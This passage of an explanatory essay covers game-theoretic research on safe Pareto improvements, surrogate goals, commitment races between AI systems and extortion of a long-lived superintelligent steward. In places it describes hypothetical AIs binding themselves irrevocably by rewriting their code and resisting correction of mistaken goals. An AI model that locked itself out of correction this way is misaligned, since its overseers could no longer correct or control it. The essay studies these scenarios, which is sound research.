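| Both pick slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60% chance that Bob's program will pick slot 1 if hers always does, and a 40% chance that it will pick slot 2 regardless. Always picking slot 1 is then worth 1.8 to her on average, while slot 2 is worth 1, so she insists on slot 1. Bob has the corresponding beliefs about Alice's program, so he insists on slot 2. They never meet, although each made the best choice given what they believed.

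A renegotiation program adds a second stage to such a default program:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its default.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. It looks up which outcome it would accept in place of that result. The replacement must be at least as good for both players.
4. If the other program names the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise the default result stands.

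If both programs replace a failed meeting with slot 3, Alice and Bob get 1 each instead of 0.

Alice has to decide whether to add the renegotiation stage before she knows what program Bob has submitted. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding it never hurts her if she is certain that Bob won't punish her for it. Not punishing her means that his program treats hers exactly as it would treat her default alone, unless the two programs renegotiate. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, or names a different replacement from hers, she gets what she would have got anyway. If it names the same one, she does at least as well. She may be indifferent between adding the stage and leaving it out, so the result also assumes that players renegotiate when doing so doesn't make them worse off.

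The condition is easy to break by accident. In the paper's example, the accommodating program gives in only if the other player's code reads "always Slot 1". Once Alice adds a renegotiation stage, her code no longer matches. If Bob's program checks for that exact text and doesn't renegotiate, it picks Slot 2, and Alice loses the payoff of 3 she would have got in 60% of cases. For the condition to hold, Bob's program has to ignore the added stage and respond to the default program inside it.

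### The payoff floor

Renegotiation still fails if Alice and Bob name different replacements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap improves on. The players must use the same rule, but agreeing on one is like agreeing on a programming language, because anyone who dislikes the rule can compensate by adjusting their set.

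Some replacements are safe to offer even to an opponent who drives a hard bargain. The Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin's work, gives each player the lowest payoff that he or she gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else:

floorᵢ = the minimum of uᵢ(a) over all efficient outcomes a.

If Alice and Bob can use lotteries, their efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and any lottery between the two. Each player gets between 1 and 3 in these outcomes, so the floor for both is 1, which is what a player gets by giving in completely.

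After a failed meeting, Alice can offer to accept any outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 and her at least 1. Bob can make the same offer with the roles reversed. Both offers include the outcome where each player gets 1, so neither needs to know in advance what the other will propose.

Whether Alice should offer more depends on how Bob would react. Suppose he gives in to her with probability 60%, as she believes, and otherwise insists on slot 2.

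| What Alice accepts after a clash | Her average payoff if Bob doesn't react | Bob's payoff from a clash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 0 |
| The floor, 1 each | 2.2 | 1 |
| An even lottery between slots 1 and 2 | 2.6 | 2 |

If Alice accepts the even lottery, Bob gets more by clashing than the 1 he gets by giving in, so he has a reason to stop giving in. Alice would then get 2, less than the 2.2 she expects if she offers only the floor. With that offer, Bob gets 1 whether he gives in or clashes, so he gains nothing by becoming tougher.

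But he also loses nothing. Without the offer, clashing with Alice would have left him with 0. If the offer makes him always insist on slot 2, her payoff drops to 1, which is worse than the 1.8 she expected without renegotiating. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out this weakness, and the Center on Long-Term Risk now says that the published algorithm needs reworking. The likely repair is to offer the floor only if Bob's program doesn't bargain harder against people who offer it. Bob would then lose the fallback if he bargained harder. The repair looks straightforward, but the Center hasn't yet formally confirmed that it works.

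The published theorem avoids the problem by assumption. Each player must be certain that adding these offers won't provoke the other, except perhaps into making similar offers. And if the players add outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the old choice, the rule for choosing from the overlap must not pick something worse than the old choice for anyone.

The sets must also depend on the opponent's program. Suppose that against one of Bob's possible programs, renegotiation would have given Alice 2 and Bob 0.8. If Alice always accepted the outcome where both get 1, the rule might select that outcome instead, giving her 1 rather than 2. Against this program, she should add only outcomes that give Bob 1 and her at least 2.

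DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee everyone at least the floor. If players choose such programs whenever they are indifferent, everyone gets at least that much.

How much the floor helps depends on the game. If two nuclear powers would each rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the floor rules out annihilation. But in the Demand Game, invading an undefended country is an efficient outcome that leaves the victim with −5, so the floor for each country is −5. War gives each country −3, which is already above the floor, so the floor guarantee would not prevent war, although the parliaments' instructions to send leaders would.

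More rounds of renegotiation don't guarantee a higher result. Suppose the assistants have ten rounds and must improve on the previous result each time. Alice believes that by the last round Bob will let her have about 2.9, as long as she has conceded 1.1 to him. She therefore raises her offer by only 0.01 per round. Bob believes the same about her and does the same. They finish with 1.1 each, although an even lottery would have given them 2 each. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for any number of rounds, some beliefs keep the result arbitrarily close to the floor. Players with more modest expectations could do much better.

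### Promises that others can check afterwards

Renegotiation depends on programs that can read each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead ask what parties can achieve using only promises that others can check afterwards. The parties can then play the game themselves and don't need representatives with altered values.

The simplest such promise is disarmament, in which a player gives up certain actions. Suppose two companies are in a patent dispute, and each can hire an aggressive law firm. Hiring one raises a company's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, whatever else they do. Both hire one, so both end up 1 worse off than if neither had. They could instead both promise not to, and anyone could see afterwards which lawyers they had used. Every outcome of the dispute would then be better by 1 for each company. The choice between fighting and settling is otherwise the same, so by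 the assumption about isomorphic games they would resolve it the same way.

Disarmament can also change how the parties play. If Aliceland and Bobbesia only promised to leave their armies at home, both leaders would demand the desert, because a clash between leaders is harmless. Each country would then get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got the desert and a payoff of 2. The parliaments avoided this by having their commissions score the clash as a war, but nobody can verify that scoring by watching the leaders.

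Disarmaments that are safe Pareto improvements can be hard to find. Deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, even if only one of two players disarms. Checking a particular proposal is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which experts think is probably easier than NP-complete problems.

A token game lets the parties bargain on paper first. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. The most valuable arrangement gives one country control of the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. By default, neither claims the whole seaway, because doing so unilaterally would cause international outrage.

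The countries agree to write "navy" or "announcement" on slips of paper, reveal them together, and hold a lottery that depends on what they wrote.

| What the countries choose | Default payoffs | Token-game payoffs | Lottery that delivers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 20% joint control, 40% full control for each country |
| First chooses navy, second announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Full control, two-thirds for the first and one-third for the second |
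| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 50% joint control, 50% war |

Each token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the countries face the same strategic choice as before and do at least as well in every row. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but the two games match only if the number is −4.)

The last row shows the drawback of this method. The countries act on their real interests, so they will treat a clash as seriously as before only if it remains painful. If both write "navy", they must flip a coin to decide whether to fight a war that neither wants, and both would be better off breaking the agreement.

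Token games can't help in many conflicts. Suppose two of the default outcomes are already efficient. An SPI can't change the payoffs in either, but a matching token game has to convert all of a player's payoffs by one formula, m·u + b. If such a formula leaves two different numbers unchanged, it leaves every number unchanged. The Demand Game is an example, because its payoffs of 2 and 0 are efficient whichever country gets the desert. When a token game with lotteries exists, a computer can find one quickly.

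The most powerful promises depend on what each party would have done by default. If all the parties can credibly reveal this, they can promise to replace any bad combination of default actions with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an SPI then exists whenever an outcome that survives the removal of dominated actions can be improved on. If Aliceland and Bobbesia reveal that both would have sent armies to demand the desert, they can share it instead. But a country that knows about this arrangement has a reason to become one that would demand the desert by default.

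The players don't have to agree on an SPI if an outsider can choose the game, as is sometimes the case. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies someone who must choose a game for others to play but can't predict how they will play any of the options. In one example, a version of chicken matches another in which every payoff is doubled and then raised by 4. If people play matching games in matching ways, the second version is better for both players, no matter who swerves. The chooser can also rank outcomes by her own preferences instead of the players'. With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to verify but may be hard to find. With natural assumptions, such as the two about dominated actions and isomorphic games,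 simple rules for chaining and combining correspondences are enough to find every safe improvement.

### Whether earlier bargaining stays the same

Kovařík's main objection is that people who know about SPIs will prepare for conflict differently. He gives the example of a merchant who sends a caravan through a forest full of bandits. The caravan can give in to their demands or resist. It promises to respond to unarmed bandits exactly as it would to armed ones, so the bandits can leave their weapons at home. The table shows the merchant's payoffs.

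| | Armed bandits | Unarmed bandits |
|---|---|---|
| The caravan gives in | 3 | 4 |
| The caravan resists | −2 | 9 |

When all bandits carried weapons, the merchant told his caravans to give in. If 90% of them now come unarmed, giving in is worth 3.9 on average and resisting is worth 7.9, so he tells his caravans to resist everyone. This keeps the promise, because the caravans treat armed and unarmed bandits the same, but those that meet the remaining armed bandits now get into fights they would once have avoided.

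If merchants copy whichever caravans earn the most, tougher caravans will spread without anyone planning it. The bandits may eventually take up farming, which is fine. But Kovařík points out that the caravans could instead be dealing with rangers who charge travellers for keeping monsters out of the forest. If the rangers quit, both sides end up worse off than when the caravans paid.

One commenter replied that the bandits don't need to sign anything. The caravan can make its promise alone, and if the bandits still bring weapons, the caravan is no worse off. This resolves the worry about needing an agreement only if the caravan's policy stays the same. Kovařík's bandits might keep their weapons because they expect the merchant to toughen his caravans. If he has already done so, the two sides fight with real weapons.

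The commenter then suggested that bandits should trust only a stronger promise from the merchant, that the caravan will do whatever it would have done if all bandits were armed. Kovařík accepted that this would work, but he didn't see how a merchant could make such a promise, because a world without SPIs might be so different that nobody could say what the caravan would have done there. He found the promise more realistic for very powerful AI systems. On this point the objection stands for most human institutions, because a bandit can't inspect a policy that the merchant never had to write down.

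Oesterheld replied that he and others already knew about the problem and thought it was important. If he planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in twenty years, he might make many decisions differently in the meantime because he expected the goal to protect him. But he thought it was often realistic to assume that bargaining would stay the same. If an agent changes its own values right away, it makes all its later decisions with the new values. The conflict might also be an isolated dispute, which two people could leave to lawyers. Lawyers whose contracts pay them according to the altered scores have a reason to ignore a client who begs them never to give in.

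Oesterheld's first case is convincing. Once Alice minds the sphere as much as death, a tougher response would be as bad by her new values as it was by her old ones. The lawyers are a weaker example because, as Oesterheld admits, a client might choose a more aggressive lawyer after learning that a clash would be harmless. Kovařík suspects that people are better at picking such lawyers than they realise, though he expects less of this in one-off disputes. The merchant is a weaker example still, since he keeps his original values and can choose new caravans every year. The objection therefore applies mainly to principals who keep control of their representatives, and much less to an agent that changes itself before it decides how to bargain.

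### What remains open for AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help, but it doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. In its 2026 agenda, the conditions under which each system would want to take part are an open question.

Part of that question is what it means for a party's demands to stay the same. Suppose an AI demands 60% of some resource whether or not the other side joins an SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. The AI satisfies what the agenda calls participation independence, because the other side doesn't worsen its own bargaining position by joining, but it violates foreknowledge independence, because it raised its demand expecting the SPI to protect it. Kovařík's merchant likewise toughens his caravans because he expects most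 bandits to be unarmed.

In DiGiovanni and colleagues' setting, participation independence and their assumptions about beliefs are enough to make each player willing to join. Some researchers think foreknowledge independence matters too. Without it, introducing a safe Pareto improvement could make conflict more likely with parties that don't use one. The Center on Long-Term Risk hasn't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

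The assumptions about beliefs may also be wrong. An AI might avoid basing its demands on detailed information about its opponent, because the opponent could exploit this. It might instead rely on a crude signal, such as whether the opponent uses SPIs. An AI that doesn't use SPIs could then bargain harder against all opponents that do, and the conditional offer of a fallback wouldn't prevent this.

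The existing results also assume that the players choose their programs independently. Real AI systems might announce their commitments at different times to influence one another, or respond to the beliefs and decision theory behind a commitment as well as its content. Unpublished work at the Center suggests that the main argument still holds when the players don't choose simultaneously, but its researchers still need to check this.

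Oesterheld has raised the more basic problem that an SPI improves on a particular default, but a party might have another option that is better for it than both the SPI and the default. In the Demand Game, sending leaders with altered scores is better than letting the commissions pursue their countries' real interests, but this doesn't show that Aliceland should choose it over, say, ordering its commission to demand the desert no matter what. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for changes that improve on any programs the parties might submit, as renegotiation is meant to do.

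The order of decisions may also matter. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal first will care about threats against that goal when it sets its bargaining policy. If it sets the policy first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate goal later, it can be reckless because those threats don't yet matter to it. Other parties would then have less reason to threaten the surrogate goal. The agenda therefore raises the possibility that surrogate goals work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

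## Races to commit first

An AI might settle its bargaining commitments long before it considers surrogate goals, because whoever commits early often gets the better deal. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this advantage can start a race in which agents commit too soon and end up with results none of them wanted.

The argument is about agents that choose only by the consequences they expect, and so don't care how their options came about. If Bob has arranged things so that giving in is Alice's best option, she gives in, even though he did this on purpose. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" for this reason, and also "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.

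Reputation usually limits both habits. Even a child who thinks only of consequences may refuse to hand over his lunch money if giving in once would mean losing it every day. But reputation matters less when a single encounter has very high stakes, or when an agent doesn't expect to meet others who would exploit its weakness.

### Chicken without looking

Suppose Alice and Bob are playing the game of chicken with these payoffs, Alice's first.

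| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10. He swerves, and she gets 1.

This explains why Alice would want to commit before Bob does, but not why she would do it without checking on him first. Checking would let her throw out her wheel if Bob still has his, and swerve if he doesn't. But if Bob can predict that she will look and adjust, he has a reason to throw out his wheel before she looks.

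Let s be the probability Alice assigns to Bob learning her policy and adapting to it. Otherwise, he has already committed to going straight.

| Alice's policy | Bob adapts to her | Bob has already committed | Average if s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight whatever Bob does | 1 | −10 | −0.1 |
| Look first, then respond | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Committing without looking is better when s − 10(1 − s) is greater than −1, which is when s is above 9/11, or about 82%. If Alice and Bob misjudge each other and both put s at 90%, each correctly calculates from that estimate that committing is better, so they both throw out their wheels and lose 10 each.

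A worse crash makes the gamble less attractive. If each driver would lose 1,000 in a crash, Alice would have to be 99.8% sure that Bob would adapt. But if she would also lose 500 by swerving, a chance of just under 50% would be enough. The race is therefore most dangerous between agents that can hardly bear to concede, or that are very confident the other side will concede.

According to Kokotajlo, which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. If Alice works out in her head that Bob will go straight, she has the same reason to swerve as if she had watched him throw out the wheel. An agent may therefore want to commit before it has thought much about its opponents, and perhaps before it has thought much about anything. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and either can end the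 game by taking the larger share of a growing pot. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each has a reason to stop just before the other does.

One commenter on his post suggested that Alice could wear a blindfold. If Bob knows she can't see him, he knows that throwing out his wheel to show his commitment won't influence her. But each driver still has to guess what the other will do, and can guess wrong.

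### Two demands for 60%

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is concerned about the same problem between AI systems. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's move.

Suppose the successors fight and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100%. An AI that waits will settle for 40%, because the other will have locked in 60%. An AI that locks in its own demand gets 60% unless the other does the same during the delay. If it puts the chance of this at d, it expects to get 60(1 − d)%, which is more than 40% as long as d is below one third. Faster verification would make it rarer for both to lock in 60%, but each AI would still want to be first.

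Two agents' demands can be incompatible even when neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo describes two AIs that think briefly about commitment races and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Many years later they meet and find they disagree about what bullying is. One thinks it means demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other thinks it means demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give, which is the same fraction for each side of the most it could gain.

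For example, suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of energy, and the second can't use more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 67 and the second 33, so each gets about two thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI has committed to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war over a difference of 17 units.

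One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this, since people can. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early acts on an AI before it is wise in all the relevant ways. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are rare among people today. He points out that an AI can bind itself just by changing its code, which people cannot do. For example, a friend of his used to threaten as a toddler to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make herself do it.

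He isn't certain the problem is big, and in later comments he was fairly hopeful. Most people would pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is uncommon because governments suppress it. He expects that AIs with no more than human skill would probably squabble a bit and then set up norms and some kind of government. Another commenter thought this too optimistic and argued that human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and reasonably content because they need the victims' labour, while a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and hand over everything.

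### Refusing to reward early demands

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. His example is the ultimatum game with $10 to divide, where he considers $5 each fair. He accepts a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9. In both cases the other player gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky's response depends only on the size of the demand.

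This removes the profit from greedy demands if the other player knows about the policy when choosing what to demand. If he locked in a demand for $6 without knowing, he can't change it. Yudkowsky then gets $4 about five times out of six, or $3.33 on average, instead of a certain $4. An average loss of 67 cents is small in a game for $10, but if refusing meant a war between superintelligences, a one-in-six chance of refusal would be a disaster.

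Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky. By Kokotajlo's own definition, an agent that turns down $4 because the demand was unfair is not a consequentialist, so his argument doesn't apply to it. He worries about the AIs people will actually build. In standard game theory, an agent makes the best response to whatever others are doing, and an AI that starts out this way might get caught in a race before it adopts a better approach. Another commenter, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that anyone knew how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to solve.

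DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, criticizes the proposal more directly. He calls it the Fair Policy, under which an agent demands a fair share and refuses unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. The policy solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair, or if the other side chooses its policy in response to yours. But an agent that follows the Fair Policy doesn't adjust to the other side's demands, to avoid being exploited. The other side may refuse to adjust to the Fair Policy for the same reason.

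The researcher Martín Soto makes a similar point. Someone who thinks that $6 for himself and $4 for Yudkowsky is fair could punish Yudkowsky for holding out for $5. Yudkowsky's best response would then be to lower his idea of a fair share to $4. Each side is trying to train the other, and the logic of the game doesn't determine which one should adapt.

A more forgiving version, also from Yudkowsky, lets the two sides make a series of offers. An agent starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each side. If the other side rejects this, the agent offers 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98. The other side gets less with every step, so it gains nothing by claiming that fairness entitles it to more. The two sides can still reach a deal that wastes a little value but is much better than fighting.

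DiGiovanni accepts all this, provided both sides take part. He imagines an AI called Clippy, which is sure that a friendlier AI will back down if the only alternative is a costly fight. If Clippy agrees to the series of offers, the friendlier AI can demand more without risking that fight, so Clippy declines. Safe Pareto improvements face the same difficulty when one side expects the other to toughen its demands.

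This disagreement rests on whether more intelligence would help. DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, in which everyone prefers the same outcome but has trouble getting there, from bargaining problems, in which the parties want different outcomes. Two AIs can solve a prisoner's dilemma by using programs that cooperate only with each other. In chicken, no outcome is best for both, so skill at the prisoner's dilemma doesn't carry over. Skill at science or engineering doesn't carry over either, because scientists and engineers don't face an opponent in nature who chooses demands by anticipating theirs.

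AIs might not all learn the same lesson from experience either. An AI that has mostly met opponents who give in easily will learn to demand a lot, while one that has mostly met stubborn opponents will learn caution. Each may have learned the policy that works best in its own surroundings. An AI may also have to make important bargains well before it reaches its full capability. Even so, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and that fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because more agents accept them, but he objects to treating this as certain.

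### Updateless agents

An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because it can wait until Bob makes his demand and then do whatever it would have judged best to commit to beforehand. DiGiovanni accepts that this could save an agent from careless commitments, such as insisting on a Nash split only because it had never heard of other fair splits. The agent would still have to convince others that it reasons this way.

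But updateless drivers can still crash in a game of chicken. Each avoids letting the other's choice influence its own, since the other could exploit that. They are then back to choosing at the same time, and each goes straight if it started out confident enough that the other would swerve.

Soto describes this as a trade-off that no decision theory has yet avoided. Alice can avoid a crash by letting her choice depend on what she learns about Bob, but he can then use this to control her. Ignoring what she learns prevents this control, but she may crash. She can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would itself depend on what she had learned.

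Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to fear information, since it reacts to each fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed with this description but argued that the past self has to decide which facts should affect the agent's actions, and that the right decision depends on what it believes about other agents. Two agents with different starting beliefs can each choose the best policy by their own standards and still end up at war.

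Soto puts the chance that most superintelligences could easily coordinate below 50%, though they might find a way out that people can't see. Some tasks, such as beating a human at Go, get easier as an agent gets smarter, but beating a copy of yourself doesn't get easier. He thinks bargaining between superintelligences may be more like the second task, because they get better at cooperating but also at gaining an edge over each other. But he also notes that agents that stake everything on their first guess about others may not survive as long as agents that observe others before they act, although the cautious ones may lose resources to bullies.

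Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could keep studying bargaining in general, but avoid thinking in detail about what particular opponents might commit to until it has found a policy it trusts. This seems sensible, though the AI has to think of it before it has learned too much.

### Commitments with a waiting period

Filip Sondej proposes that agents record their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international register, with these rules:

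1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, for example one minute.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or revoke it, and reveals the decision afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment, so the agent has no reason to leak it.
3. The decision can depend on another agent's decision only if the other commitment becomes binding earlier.

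In Sondej's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If only one swerves, he loses 20 and the other gains 10. One second after the start, Alice commits to going straight. Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. Ordinarily they would crash and both lose 100. Under these rules, Bob can submit the decision "revoke if Alice keeps her commitment". Alice can't make her decision depend on Bob's, so she decides to keep her commitment. Bob's commitment is then revoked, and he swerves.

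A further rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob. Bob can then offer that, if she revokes her commitment, he will stop his car, declare her the braver driver and pay her 1. If she accepts, she gets 11 instead of 10, and he loses 1 instead of 20.

Under the protocol, whoever commits first still has an advantage, but speed no longer matters after that. Bob could also keep his commitment, hoping that Alice will back down, though he now has a safe alternative.

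Sondej thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use the system. An AI that can bind itself by rewriting its code doesn't need a register. An agent could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted go-between to submit it, which would make the commitment credible before the delay ended. Agents that already have an advantage in making ruthless commitments would oppose the rules, so Sondej suggests introducing them before anyone knows who those agents will be. The protocol can't help parties that share no system, such as civilizations that haven't met.

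### A solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.) On this view, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it looks at the other side's commitment and before it has thought so much that others can no longer work out what it decided.

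Both sides would then commit without seeing each other's demands, so the demands might still overlap. The post proposes a rule to keep the damage small. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. If both start with 50%, both end up with 47%.

The extra punishment is there to discourage greed. If each side only cut the other down to 49%, a player could demand 70% at no risk. He would get 70% from anyone who asked for just 30%, and still keep 49% against everyone else.

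Under the same rule, two AIs that each demand t% would both get (200 − 3t)%, as long as this isn't negative. The two AIs that each demand 60% would therefore get 20% each, which is poor but better than nothing. If they both demanded two thirds or more, they would destroy the whole pie. The rule therefore works well only if the two sides already have similar guesses about what is fair.

Within days, the post's author worried that an agent might imagine the other side accurately by accident while still thinking, and so come under its influence before committing. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but then found what might be a fatal flaw.

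Suppose Alice has committed to refusing unfair demands, and she meets an agent that irrevocably demanded 90% before it knew anything about her policy. She gets nothing if she refuses and 10% if she yields. She could make an exception for agents that bound themselves before they could have known that she would yield. The exception doesn't encourage anyone to make such demands, because it applies only to agents that didn't know about it, so she seems to lose nothing by adding it. But if everyone adds this exception, agents that blindly demand 90% do very well, and agents will race to commit first again.

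A commenter replied that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become so stubborn. If stubborn agents were usually made that way by someone who wanted an unfair share, others will learn to refuse them all. The author thought this might be right, since even a simple agent could perhaps predict some of a more complex one's reasoning. But the remaining claim was much weaker than the title. If both sides commit blindly and their demands overlap slightly, the rule can stop the overlap from growing into a disaster.

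### Surrogate goals in the race

Adopting a surrogate goal is itself a commitment, and Alice has a reason to make it early. If Bob has already bound himself to kill her unless she pays, he can no longer switch to threatening the sphere.

But a surrogate goal is much safer to adopt in a hurry than a commitment to demand 60%. If two agents adopt surrogate goals at the same time, their commitments don't conflict, because neither has claimed a larger share. As long as the goal is threatener-neutral, nobody has a reason to prevent it by committing first.

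Hardening is different because a commitment never to give in conflicts with any commitment to carry out threats regardless. Baumann therefore suggests adopting the surrogate goal before hardening. In the earlier example, hardening would save the target 100 in ransoms but might provoke 300 worth of punishment. If Alice is the target and thinks the chance of punishment is only 20%, she expects to lose 60 by hardening, which is less than the 100 in ransoms, so she hardens. If the extortionist punishes her and she has no surrogate goal, she loses 300. If she adopted one beforehand and he believes it is real, he makes spheres instead, and she loses nothing by her original standards.

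The surrogate goal doesn't make her more reckless about hardening, because she now minds the spheres as much as the original harm.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) can also make a collision less harmful without preventing it. Suppose the two AIs that might each demand 60% add an instruction for their successors not to fight if both demands turn out to be locked in. Each side instead takes 40%, which is what it would have got by giving in. Both successors still demand 60%, and a fifth of the resource is wasted, but getting 40% is far better than fighting and getting nothing.

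The clause also strengthens the incentive to race. Without the clause, an AI would lock in its demand only if it put the chance of a collision, d, below one third. With it, the AI's expected payoff from locking in is 60(1 − d) + 40d, which is never less than the 40 it gets by waiting, so both AIs would lock in their demands however likely a collision was. As with the payoff floor, each side would have to withhold the clause from opponents that bargain harder because of it.

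The clause also has to be in place before the successors' commitments become binding. DiGiovanni warns that AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make commitments that rule out SPIs. A successor ordered to demand 60% and fight otherwise can't accept a harmless substitute for the fight. One suggestion from the discussion of commitment races is to set up such fallbacks early and let smarter AIs choose the demands later.

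An agent that changes its values in a hurry can also make a mistake. Suppose Alice, afraid that Bob is about to commit, adopts an aversion to all platinum spheres and forgets to specify a size. Jewellers make small ones every day, so she starts spending her money to stop them. If someone points out the mistake, she won't want to correct it, because agents normally have reason to preserve their goals, and stopping the jewellers is now one of hers. If she has also given herself a penalty for changing her values, the mistake is even harder to correct.

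Describing an enemy badly could start a war, as it did between Kokotajlo's two punishers of bullies, whereas describing a sphere badly wastes money. Kokotajlo fears that an AI with good values could get into such fights with agents that have different values, and that people would then wish they had built one that cared only about paperclips. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to this.

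A waiting period like Sondej's could help with amendments too. If Alice announced the aversion a month before it took effect, she would still be judging it by her original values when she noticed the jewellers, and she could add the missing diameter. But Bob could threaten her life during that month.

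## Extortion of a long-lived steward by rivals or aliens

A civilization might one day entrust its future to a steward, a superintelligent AI that looks after its interests for millions of years. Over that time, the AI could encounter many extortionists. Some might demand resources, and others might demand that it change its goals.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI will make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Such an institution could store many copies of its goals and use digital error correction to keep them intact. It would stop only if something outside stopped it or if its own goals implied that it should. An extortionist too weak to overpower a steward might therefore still succeed by making surrender the best choice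 under the steward's existing goals.

### Rivals at home

Finnveden and colleagues think a steward could probably keep its lead if it started with far more military and economic power than anyone else. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and from settling empty parts of space, where they could grow until they posed a threat.

The crudest method of surveillance would be to assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight chips that together probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall and think much less surveillance would be enough. They are least sure about hacking, because a centralized world may have weaknesses that someone could exploit everywhere at once. Anyone who found such a weakness could use it to threaten the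 steward.

Several AIs might also become powerful at about the same time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this with the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, the time the next AI needs to prepare a defence, and the lag between the two AIs. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes about 6 days, a defence takes 3 days and the lag is 60 days, the leader is almost certain to end up alone. If an attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15 days, the chance of that is about 0.3%.

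Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that conditions favour the leader. But they tentatively think humanity would be safer with several AIs, because a single winner might have bad values, while a large group would probably include some AIs on humanity's side. The drawback, in their view, is that AIs that keep fighting could harm human bystanders. Extortion makes this drawback worse, because a steward with powerful neighbours may have to deal with their threats indefinitely.

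Groups that live together peacefully could also threaten each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, presents trade between groups with different values as promising but treats threats as a serious danger. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

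Even a few executed threats could do great damage. Suppose, as a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise* does, that people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and 99% on good things. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is still worth 98% of its maximum. But if harm counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing.

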